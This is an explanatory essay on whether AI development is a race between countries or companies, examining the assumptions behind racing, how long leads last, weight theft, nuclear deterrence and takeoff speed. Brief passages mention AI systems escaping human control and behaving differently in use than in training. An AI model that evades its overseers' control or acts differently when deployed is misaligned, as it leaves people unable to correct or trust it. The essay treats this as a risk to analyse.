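# Arguments for treating AI as a race to be first, and what they assume

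## What it means to call AI development a race

An AI race is a competition between countries or companies to be the first to develop a powerful form of artificial intelligence. Politicians and executives mostly use the phrase for the rivalry between the United States and China. It applies equally well to the contest among the few companies, most of them American, that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Many people who use the phrase are describing what they see. Others are arguing, for several quite different reasons, that a particular country or company should try to win. Critics reply that such a race raises the risk of war and of losing control of the technology, and some of them doubt that the United States and China are racing at all.

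### Basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whatever its design. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. They think AGI's consequences could match those of the Industrial Revolution, which would make it transformative too. But AI could be one without being the other. A system with large gaps in its abilities might still transform the economy, and AGI might take a long time to transform anything if, as sceptics point out, even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and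 production.

Writers define AGI differently. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it as a system that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. Some researchers hold that AGI already exists. Politicians use such terms even more loosely. At the Asia-Pacific summit of November 2026, President Trump described the United States as the world leader in "superintelligence" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026); he seems to have meant the AI that American companies already make. Competitors who disagree about what AGI is will also disagree about whether anyone has reached it, which is a problem if reaching it is supposed to decide the race.

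Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers or users intend. Rendall and colleagues give two reasons why this is hard. The first is that designers may specify the wrong objective. The second is that training rewards a system for its behavior, but why it behaves that way is largely unknown, so a system that behaved well in training might behave quite differently in use.

Racing means choosing AI policy or strategy mainly to reach a given capability before competitors do. A company that builds quickly mainly because customers pay for better models is not racing in this sense, and neither is a government that funds AI research mainly to raise productivity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a similar definition and conclude from it that, in practice, a racer avoids rules and voluntary limits that would slow its own frontier development and tries to slow everyone else's.

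### Priority, speed and lead

Someone who advises a developer or country to race may want it to reach a given AI capability first (priority), reach it soon (speed), or gain a lead. A lead is the time between one developer or country reaching the capability and its nearest competitor doing so.

An invented example shows the difference between reaching AGI sooner and reaching it before a rival. Suppose that country A would reach AGI in 2032 and country B in 2033. A scientific advance that both can use brings each date forward by two years, but A's lead is still one year. Now suppose instead that A cuts off B's supply of advanced chips, which delays B until 2035. A's lead grows to three years, but AGI comes no sooner. If A then spends two extra years on testing, it arrives in 2034, still first, with its lead cut from three years to one.

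Real proposals divide in the same way. Freeing domestic companies from regulation aims at speed (and at priority, if the race is close), while export controls on chips aim at a lead. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for companies to pace their development, he accepted that the American lead over China limits how much they can slow down. As in the example, the leader can wait for as long as its lead lasts and still come first.

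People can easily defend one of these goals with a reason that supports another. Someone who wants AI to cure diseases has a reason to want speed, but not to care whether the cure comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou. Someone who fears Chinese domination has a reason to want the United States ahead, but might be just as satisfied if both countries moved at half the pace.

### What a race needs that ordinary competition lacks

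A race is a competition with a finish line, at least two rivals trying to reach it, and a prize that goes mainly to the winner. Most competition lacks at least one of these. Carmakers have competed for more than a century, and the firm in second place still sells cars. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say there is no such thing as a GDP race, because no level of output ends the contest.

The two philosophers treat a decisive strategic advantage as both the finish line and the prize. The term is Nick Bostrom's, and it means an advantage large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. They argue that if AI confers no such advantage, the losers could catch up in time, or at least band together against the winner, and coming second would be much less terrible.

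Yet many people who talk of winning have a different goal in mind. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, described a goal about market share when he said in 2025 that he would define winning as the whole world consolidating around American technology (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares such an economic victory to securing oil, and a military one to building nuclear weapons.

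Officials who agree that America must win the AI race can still disagree about whether to license a chip export, depending on what they think winning means. Sacks cited the need to win when he defended selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. If winning means that the world runs on American technology, each foreign sale helps. If it means reaching AGI first or fielding better weapons, the same sale is a worry, since the buyer might pass the chips to a rival or fail to keep out the rival's spies.

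In *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, Anthropic objected to the word "race" because it can give the false impression of a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. The company described an ongoing contest on four fronts: who builds the most capable models, who puts them to use at home, whose technology the rest of the world adopts, and which countries stay politically stable through the economic upheaval. It ranked model capability as the most important, but warned that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply.

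The correction is sensible, but it makes racing harder to argue for. Without a finish line there is no special moment to be first, so the case has to rest on keeping a lead year after year. Anthropic accepts roughly this. It asks for tighter export controls and measures against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. But in the same paper it also predicts that an advantage in computing power will compound into better algorithms and then into a durable lead, as AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic has therefore rejected the metaphor but kept part of what made it persuasive, because a lead that reinforces itself in this way would be very like a finish line.

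Calling AI development a race also assumes something about who is competing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If that is right, the usual remedy of removing burdens from American companies would speed up all the competitors at once and barely change the order between countries. What China is actually doing is a large empirical question.

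### The assumptions behind racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the view that a country, most often the United States, should race to AGI. These are the first four listed below. Advocates tend to leave the fifth unstated.

1. It is technically feasible to build AGI, or some comparably powerful AI, soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will hold a decisive strategic advantage.
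3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who holds that advantage.
4. Some other actor is racing to AGI or is likely to.
5. The winner can control what it builds.

Feasibility matters mostly for urgency. If AGI were a century away, few governments would reorganise their policy around it.

The belief in decisive advantage starts with the idea that AGI could do most or all human work. Large numbers of AI systems working together could speed up technology and economic growth, and enough economic and technological superiority would then become military superiority. Each of these steps could fail or take longer than the lead lasts. The phrase "while competitors do not" also contains a substantial assumption, that the gap will be wide enough for the holder of AGI to use.

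The two assumptions, that AGI is near and that a small head start could become an enormous one, are connected. Many advocates expect an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI speeds up the making of the next. That expectation makes both assumptions easier to believe, so someone who comes to doubt it should become less confident in both.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish a self-interested and a moral version of the claim that it matters who wins. The self-interested version applies to any state that would be at a rival's mercy if the rival won, so Beijing can use it as well as Washington can. The moral version holds that the world would be much better off if one particular country won. An advocate might argue, for instance, that liberal democracies are less likely to abuse such power. Because the moral version is more demanding, requiring a comparison between the possible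 winners, they aim their criticism at the self-interested version.

Calling AI development a race also assumes that rivals are trying to build AGI quickly. If none are, a country has no urgent need to hurry and can take as much time as it likes over safety. Unlike the other assumptions, this one can become true because of a country's own behaviour, since a government that announces a race gives its rivals a reason to start one.

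The assumption that AGI will give a decisive advantage to whoever controls it contains a second assumption, that whoever builds AGI will control it. Rendall and colleagues make this explicit. They write that an arms race has always carried two risks, that a rival will overtake you and that the contest will end in war. Racing to superintelligence adds a third, that the system escapes human control, in which case the country that built it has won nothing. Advocates of racing can reply that progress in alignment may depend on having more capable systems, both to study and to use as research assistants, so slowing down would slow safety research as well. Whether racing makes control less likely is an empirical question, but whatever the answer, the winner would still need to control AGI to gain the advantage.

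Even if all five are true, they leave out how likely a party is to win and how much danger racing adds. At most one party can win, and as Rendall and his co-authors point out, nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. Anyone who recommends racing has to multiply the value of winning by the chance of winning, then weigh the result against the added danger.

### How the language spread

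In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* says the plan presents AI as a pillar of national strength. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing a race to the same year. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. The Biden administration introduced broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022.

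Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the talk was mostly about general technological and military standing. Afterwards, some of Biden's officials grew concerned about AGI in particular. Transformer lists three ideas that became popular in Washington: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. On this view, the race would end when someone reached AGI. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a widely read essay that the free world's survival was at stake. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made one of the plainest official arguments for being first when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

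Trump returned to office in January 2025 and soon signed an order on sustaining America's "global AI dominance". That July, his administration put the words "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan, which calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win. The same month, Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) described the race as having no clear prize or finish line, and observed that victories in the nuclear and space races had not lasted long or meant much.

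In September 2026, a day after Amodei proposed pacing frontier AI development, a reporter in Ireland asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). In that phrase he assumed that the winner takes all, without saying what one has to do to win. He also held that winning would itself help to address the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded the next day by warning against "fear-mongering" and "malicious competition", as Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power* reports.

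### Who promotes the race, and whether it matters

Many of the people who describe AI development as a race make money from AI. *When the Chips Are Down* (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, 2026) examines how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China to advance its policy aims. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing senators after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, invoked China when they pressed for a larger Pentagon budget for AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over roughly the same years, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won a deal worth $249 million.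 Shortly after his essay appeared, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

Other researchers have found much the same pattern. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) compares the companies' responses to the government's request for advice on the AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Anthropic and Google also wrote in terms of competition. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race idea a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) puts more weight on officials and policy experts, who came to see AI as a national security matter because it has military as well as civilian uses.

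This is good evidence that companies have cited the race when asking for things they wanted, but weaker evidence that doing so got them those things. Palantir's contracts came in the same period as its warnings, though the Pentagon might have bought the software anyway. The companion article also concedes that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns.

Proving that advocates of racing are self-interested would not refute their argument. Whether AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage depends on technology and military power, not on who profits from saying so. An arms manufacturer may profit from warning of an invasion and still be right. Both sides also face accusations about their motives, so treating those accusations as refutations would rule out both positions. In the same week of September 2026, Trump claimed that critics of AI were serving China, and Vice President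 Vance said that AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" looked to him a bit like a Trojan horse.

What a motive can properly do is lower the value of testimony. Outsiders cannot easily check a company's claims about how close it is to AGI, or about how far China has got, and they have to take part of it on trust. They should trust it less when the speaker gains by their believing it. For the same reason, ten companies with a shared interest in a claim are not ten independent witnesses to it. The claims then need checking by other means, and there are several of them to check, because the case for racing is really five arguments:

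- Whoever first controls transformative AI will gain an advantage that latecomers cannot undo, so a country or company should make sure that it is the one to get it.
- Because powerful AI could entrench the political system that leads in it, democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states.
- A developer or country that is well ahead can afford to pause and make its systems safe, while one with a rival close behind cannot.
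- Somebody is going to build transformative AI whatever anyone else does, so it had better be the developers who take the most care.
- Transformative AI would cure diseases and make people much richer, so the sooner it arrives the better, whoever builds it.

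## The value of being first: decisive advantage and how long a lead lasts

The security argument for racing is that the first country to build sufficiently powerful AI could gain a military advantage that nobody could ever take away. Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether one AI project might pull so far ahead of the others that it could decide the world's future alone. Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner applied it to the rivalry with China in his essay *Situational Awareness*. The argument has five premises:

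1. AI systems will be able to do the work of scientists and engineers, and a country that has such systems can run enormous numbers of them.
2. They will get through decades of military research in a few years.
3. The leading country will turn the results into working weapons before its rivals can.
4. Those weapons will defeat anything a rival can use to deter an attack, including nuclear missiles.
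5. The leader can then prevent its rivals from ever catching up.

Aschenbrenner illustrates the effect of better technology with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give the same kind of superiority, because AI systems doing research would make decades of progress in that time.

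The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but still fell far short of domination, since Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. The war is good evidence of what a technological lead can do on a battlefield, but it doesn't support the last two premises.

### How large an advantage each conclusion needs

People who say it would be valuable to be first may mean quite different things, and the larger the advantage they expect, the more risk it could justify.

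| Advantage | What its holder can do | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary first-mover gain | Profit from a new capability, or surprise an enemy with it, until others copy it | Investing in AI and adopting it quickly |
| Large but contestable advantage | Drive harder bargains and win more wars, at a real cost, while rivals work to catch up | Spending heavily to get ahead and stay there |
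| Decisive strategic advantage | Impose its will on every other country and keep them all from catching up | Accepting grave risks in order to be first |

Much of what governments want from AI requires far less than world domination. Better air defences, for example, would be worth having even if a rival matched them two years later. But a country that misses such a gain can try again, so it would be foolish to accept a substantial chance of catastrophe to get it.

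Mateusz, who wrote about the question for the research group Convergence Analysis, complains that advocates of racing seldom explain what they would do with an advantage that fell short of decisive. He points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to get the governments it wanted. But American forces did overthrow the Taliban and Saddam Hussein within weeks. They could not control what came next without more deaths and spending than Americans would accept. An occupier with AI might manage better, since the robotic police and mass surveillance that Aschenbrenner fears dictators would use at home would also work abroad. Even so, an advocate who predicts domination has to explain how the winner would govern the losers as well as beat them.

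### From research to weapons

James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a country with a brilliant design for a drone swarm still has to build the factories to produce it and reorganise its army around it. Each stage takes thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and know things that others do not. Fearon suspects that the greatest military benefit will go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry radically more efficient, which is as much a political problem as a technical one.

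Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe reached a similar view in 2023 by studying general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, are used throughout the economy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their work as showing that the history of such technologies makes it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the weapons that matter, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast AI could help to make them. Robots still lag well behind chatbots. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), which summarises Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports that robots succeed at 12% of real-world tasks.

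Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to solve robotics, after which robots would build more robots and the leading economy might grow by tens of percent a year. He also thinks some of the most useful weapons would hardly need factories. For example, superhuman hacking might shut down a rival's armed forces before the leader had put its AI to work anywhere else.

The answer about hacking is the stronger of the two, and recent events give it some support. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. In June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model appeared. But organisations disclose vulnerabilities to fix them, and Anthropic used its head start for defence by giving its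 partners early access so they could do this. An attacker with the same head start would have had only months before others had the same capability.

Fearon adds that the effects of a cyberattack on command systems would be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with physical force. He concedes that a country able to find and remove every intrusion in its own systems while disabling its enemy's systems could gain a great deal, at least in the short run.

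Electricity took decades to transform industry because people had to redesign their factories around it. An AI that could redesign the factories itself might avoid that delay. For less capable AI, the slow spread of earlier technologies remains a good guide.

### Whether a lead grows or shrinks

Even if AI yields new weapons quickly, being first to get them may not give a country a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. Advocates of racing seem to believe that reaching some level gives a decisive advantage over everybody below it, including a rival just one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it at least as plausible that the advantage depends on the size of the gap. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, no single level guarantees a decisive advantage, and a country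 that reaches each level slightly before a rival gains no power over that rival.

Their objection counts against the slogan that whoever gets AGI first will rule the world. It is less of a problem for Aschenbrenner, whose estimates are all about leads. He says that a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and that a few months might be enough if an intelligence explosion were under way. His allies don't have to believe in sudden jumps either. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive advantage could emerge even if AI improved gradually, and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that a country whose economy grew faster than its rivals' could come to dominate them by size alone. All of these arguments assume a gap that becomes wide and does not close.

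Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American think tank RAND, proposes a way to tell leads that close from leads that widen. He models two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gap in the quality of their AI (x) and the gap in how widely they have put it to work (z). In the simplest case, once the leader's initial head start is over, the gaps change at these rates:

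dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

The number λₓ is the rate at which the quality gap grows or shrinks by itself. It is normally negative, because followers copy and learn. At −0.14, for example, the gap would halve in about five years. In an intelligence explosion, λₓ becomes positive and the gap grows by itself. The number λ_z is the equivalent rate for the gap in use, and Sytsma assumes this rate is always negative. The other two numbers link the gaps, with β measuring how much a country improves its AI by using it and ρ measuring how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

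The lead disappears only if λₓ + λ_z is less than zero and λₓλ_z is greater than βρ. Roughly, copying has to outweigh both any tendency of AI research to speed itself up and the loop in which use improves AI and better AI attracts more use. Suppose that both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. Then λₓλ_z is 0.0625 and βρ is only 0.005, so the lead disappears. Now suppose that both λs are −0.2 but β and ρ are each 0.9. Copying is still quick, since either gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing else affected it. But λₓλ_z is now 0.04 and βρ is 0.81, so the lead grows.

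Sytsma finds that a shortage of chips can help the leader stay ahead, though one might expect it to let the follower catch up. A richer country can buy more chips, run more AI, learn more from running it, earn more as a result and buy more chips again. A lead could therefore become self-sustaining without an intelligence explosion.

He then ran 4,000 simulations of a twenty-year contest, drawing the unknown numbers at random from wide ranges and giving the leader a head start of between 3 and 24 months. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs, and in about half the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower. The length of the head start barely affected how often the lead faded, but it had more effect on how extreme the gap became. Among runs where investment responded quickly, the share with a hundredfold gap rose from 46% after a three-month head start to 62% after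 a two-year one.

These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λₓ, so they are not estimates of probability. He drew λₓ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which means that in about five-eighths of the runs he assumed from the start that a lead in AI quality is self-reinforcing. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so runs produced one, about one in twenty. The simulations therefore suggest that lasting dominance depends mostly on whether AI research is self-reinforcing, but they are poor evidence that such dominance is likely.

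If AI research does feed on itself, coming second may be very hard to reverse. Sytsma tested what would happen if the follower responded once the leader was five times richer, by restricting the leader's access to chips and slowing its research. Even a strong version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of the runs with self-feeding research, compared with 93% of the runs without it.

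A decisive economic advantage in Sytsma's sense is much weaker than Bostrom's strategic one. It includes any lead that keeps widening by itself, and in the runs that never reached a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after twenty years. Even with self-feeding research, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear, and a frightened rival is unlikely to do nothing for that long. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that its makers keep control of it, and he leaves open whether so much wealth would bring military dominance.

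### Theft and copying

A country can also lose its lead through theft. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of security on which only the top level would stop a determined operation by a well-resourced state. Most observers put the leading AI companies at level two or three, and the companies could not reach level four or five within a few months. A rival may not have to steal the weights, because it can use distillation, which trains a model on a better model's answers. Catching up also tends to be easier than pushing ahead, since each advance at the frontier takes more computing power and data than the last.

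Aschenbrenner agrees about the danger. He wrote in 2024 that China could infiltrate American laboratories very easily, and that if it stole an AI able to do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion. He rejects the objection that thieves would lack the practical know-how to use what they stole, arguing that Chinese engineers already know how to train large models and that an insider could explain the remaining secrets in an hour-long call. He proposes locking down the laboratories immediately.

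If he is right about theft, a country with poorly secured laboratories that speeds up its own research also speeds up its rival's. It would need to fix its security before it could gain much by hurrying.

A thief cannot copy computing power, so a country that steals a model but has few chips can run far fewer copies of it than the country that built it. In Sytsma's terms, theft closes the gap in quality but not in hardware. But Aschenbrenner doubts that the hardware gap would last either. He thought Chinese chipmakers could probably produce adequate chips in quantity, and over the previous decade China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

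### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon uses this example to explain how nuclear weapons changed what states need to survive. Before 1945, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could attack the population, so survival depended on size, wealth and allies. A state whose nuclear weapons can survive a surprise attack can destroy an invader's cities even if its own army is losing. Even a country a hundred times richer than its rival, like the leaders in many of Sytsma's simulations, could not safely invade if the rival had such weapons.

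To escape nuclear retaliation, the leader in AI would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do both. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones could reach the land-based weapons undetected and sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

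Fearon doubts that a lead in AI would let a country disarm a nuclear-armed enemy. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, against an enemy who could set out decoys and move its weapons at random. If the enemy had 600 warheads, an attack that destroyed 99% of them would leave six. Stopping the missiles in flight looks even harder, since some can change course unpredictably. A country that no longer trusted its missiles to get through could smuggle bombs into enemy cities instead, or station its submarines in a lake, out of reach of enemy navies.

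Someone might object that we cannot know what a superintelligence would invent. Fearon replies that if we may assume any power that physics allows, no policy makes much sense, including racing, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. This addresses the open-ended version of the objection, but not the case of drones, sensors and interceptors, which extend existing technologies.

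The dispute then depends largely on whether a threatened state has time to respond. Fearon expects such a state to build more decoys, better-isolated command systems and new ways of delivering its weapons. These take time, and he acknowledges that delays could matter. A rival that started work only after the leader had superintelligence might be too late. Still, Fearon's argument is stronger as things stand, because nuclear states can see the threat coming and can begin now. They also need only a few weapons to survive, so an attacker has to find nearly all of them.

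His conclusion allows for a large but contestable advantage. He accepts that AI could help a country seize territory that matters less to its opponent, or help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Nuclear deterrence protects only the states that have nuclear weapons and the allies they are willing to defend, so other countries would have more to fear from the winner.

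### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, four years before the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. If being first with a revolutionary weapon were enough to dominate the world, the United States should have done so during those four years.

The American nuclear monopoly did not restrain the Soviet Union, which tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. It also rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States would have given up its bombs once an international authority had taken control of atomic energy. Nor did the monopoly slow the Soviet programme. Mateusz credits the Manhattan Project and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki with causing the Soviet Union to build its arsenal, though Stalin had already begun a small programme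 during the war and made it an urgent priority after Hiroshima. Spies helped him, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb and passed on its design. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the one dropped on Nagasaki.

Part of the explanation is that the American arsenal was small. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. Its bombers would have had to carry them deep into Soviet territory, and the Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. American leaders were also unwilling to start another world war and kill huge numbers of civilians in a recent ally to prevent a danger that had not yet arrived.

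An advocate of racing could argue that the United States had a decisive advantage and chose not to use it. This argument has some merit, because Bostrom's definition requires only the ability to dominate, and a less scrupulous government might have behaved differently. But in 1946 the United States could have used its advantage only by fighting a long and terrible war, so the advantage was hardly decisive. Its nuclear monopoly lasted only four years and was over by the time its arsenal had become formidable.

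For a lead in AI to work out differently from the American lead in atomic bombs, the leader would have to build up its strength much faster. This is possible because a developer can copy a trained model onto every suitable chip it owns, whereas engineers had to make each bomb separately. A government might also be more willing to use AI, since disabling an enemy's weapons with it might not kill anyone, while an atomic bomb used on an enemy's government would kill everyone nearby. Most important, AI could speed up its own improvement, but having the first bomb did not make it much easier to invent the next one. If AI does speed up its own improvement, a lead might grow instead of shrinking as the American one did.

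In other respects the leader in AI would be in a weaker position than the United States was in 1945. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then, but China now has hundreds. Soviet engineers also needed years to build a bomb from the design that Klaus Fuchs gave to Soviet spies, while a spy who copies a model's weights gets something close to the finished product.

Aschenbrenner hopes that once America is clearly going to win, it can offer its rivals a share of the benefits in exchange for a ban on further proliferation, as he says it did with nuclear technology. But the offer the United States made while it had a nuclear monopoly failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when five countries had the bomb, and Washington and Moscow promoted it together.

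### How long AI leads last now

No AI developer has recently had anything like a four-year lead. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the top position has changed hands 17 times, according to a July 2026 Epoch count reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The longest since GPT-4's was just over three months, by OpenAI's o1.

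Seven weeks somewhat understates how long companies lead, because it counts each model separately and one company can set consecutive records. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, for example, OpenAI's o3-pro comes straight after OpenAI's o3. The scores also leave out unreleased models, and a company that used one to speed up its own research could be further ahead than it looked.

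The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, roughly indicates how soon a capability becomes available to everybody. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that this lag had averaged four months, or 8 points on its index, since January. But the frontier has advanced by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. The frontier may have moved unusually fast in early 2026, or the method of dating the lag may explain the difference.

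The choice of method matters because companies release models in steps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that a laggard's new model will rarely match an earlier leader's score exactly. The lag must then be dated from the nearest leading model above it or the nearest below, and one choice overstates the lag while the other understates it. scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each side's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

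Using scores up to about December 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. Stanford's AI Index, as reported by Caixin Global in April 2026, puts the gap in test scores between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The two figures could easily both be right, because a small difference in scores can take months to make up.

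These are also gaps in model quality, and America's advantage in money and chips may last longer. The same AI Index reports $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI. If Sytsma is right that wealth can buy chips and chips can produce further progress, a country could have a modest lead in models but a much larger one in the resources for improving them.

But a lag of seven months is much shorter than the one to three years in Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War, or the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants to lock in. With the present lag, his argument holds only if a lead of months is enough, and he claims this only for the case of a rapid intelligence explosion.

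## Takeoff speed: what a lead of a few months amounts to

American developers have recently been about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A lead of that length could mean slightly better chatbots or overwhelming superiority, depending on how much AI improves in that time. People who think a short lead could be decisive expect AI to improve enormously once AI systems do much of the work of improving it. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability grows from that point.

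### Fast takeoffs without jumps

Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, by how long they would last. The research group AI Impacts describes a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes to days. In a takeoff that fast, a lead of a week would be as good as a lead of ten years, because the leader would finish before its rivals started.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, a definition AI Impacts also records. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than usual growth, since doubling in four years requires the world economy to grow by about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so.

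A fast takeoff need not be sudden, though people often confuse the two. In a sudden takeoff, AI jumps from one level of ability to a much higher one with nothing in between. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares a fast but continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which has no gaps but is too steep for anyone to want to ski down. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

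Rapid progress is enough to make a small lead matter, even if there are no sudden jumps. Evidence that technologies rarely improve in jumps therefore doesn't show that small leads are harmless.

### From months to capability

Suppose two developers' capability follows the same curve, with the follower always L months behind the leader. If C(t) is the leader's capability at time t, the follower's is C(t − L), and the leader is C(t)/C(t − L) times as capable as the follower.

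If capability doubles every d months, a leader who is L months ahead is always 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower. A four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

The ratio changes if growth accelerates. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) retells a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. Each time computers double in speed, the AI researchers running on them do too, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Capability then follows the curve k/(T − t), where T is the date at which the curve becomes vertical, and the leader is 1 + L/(T − t) times as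 capable as the follower.

Percentage growth could also slow down. If capability rises from zero by the same amount every month, the leader stays the same absolute distance ahead, but the ratio of its capability to the follower's shrinks towards 1.

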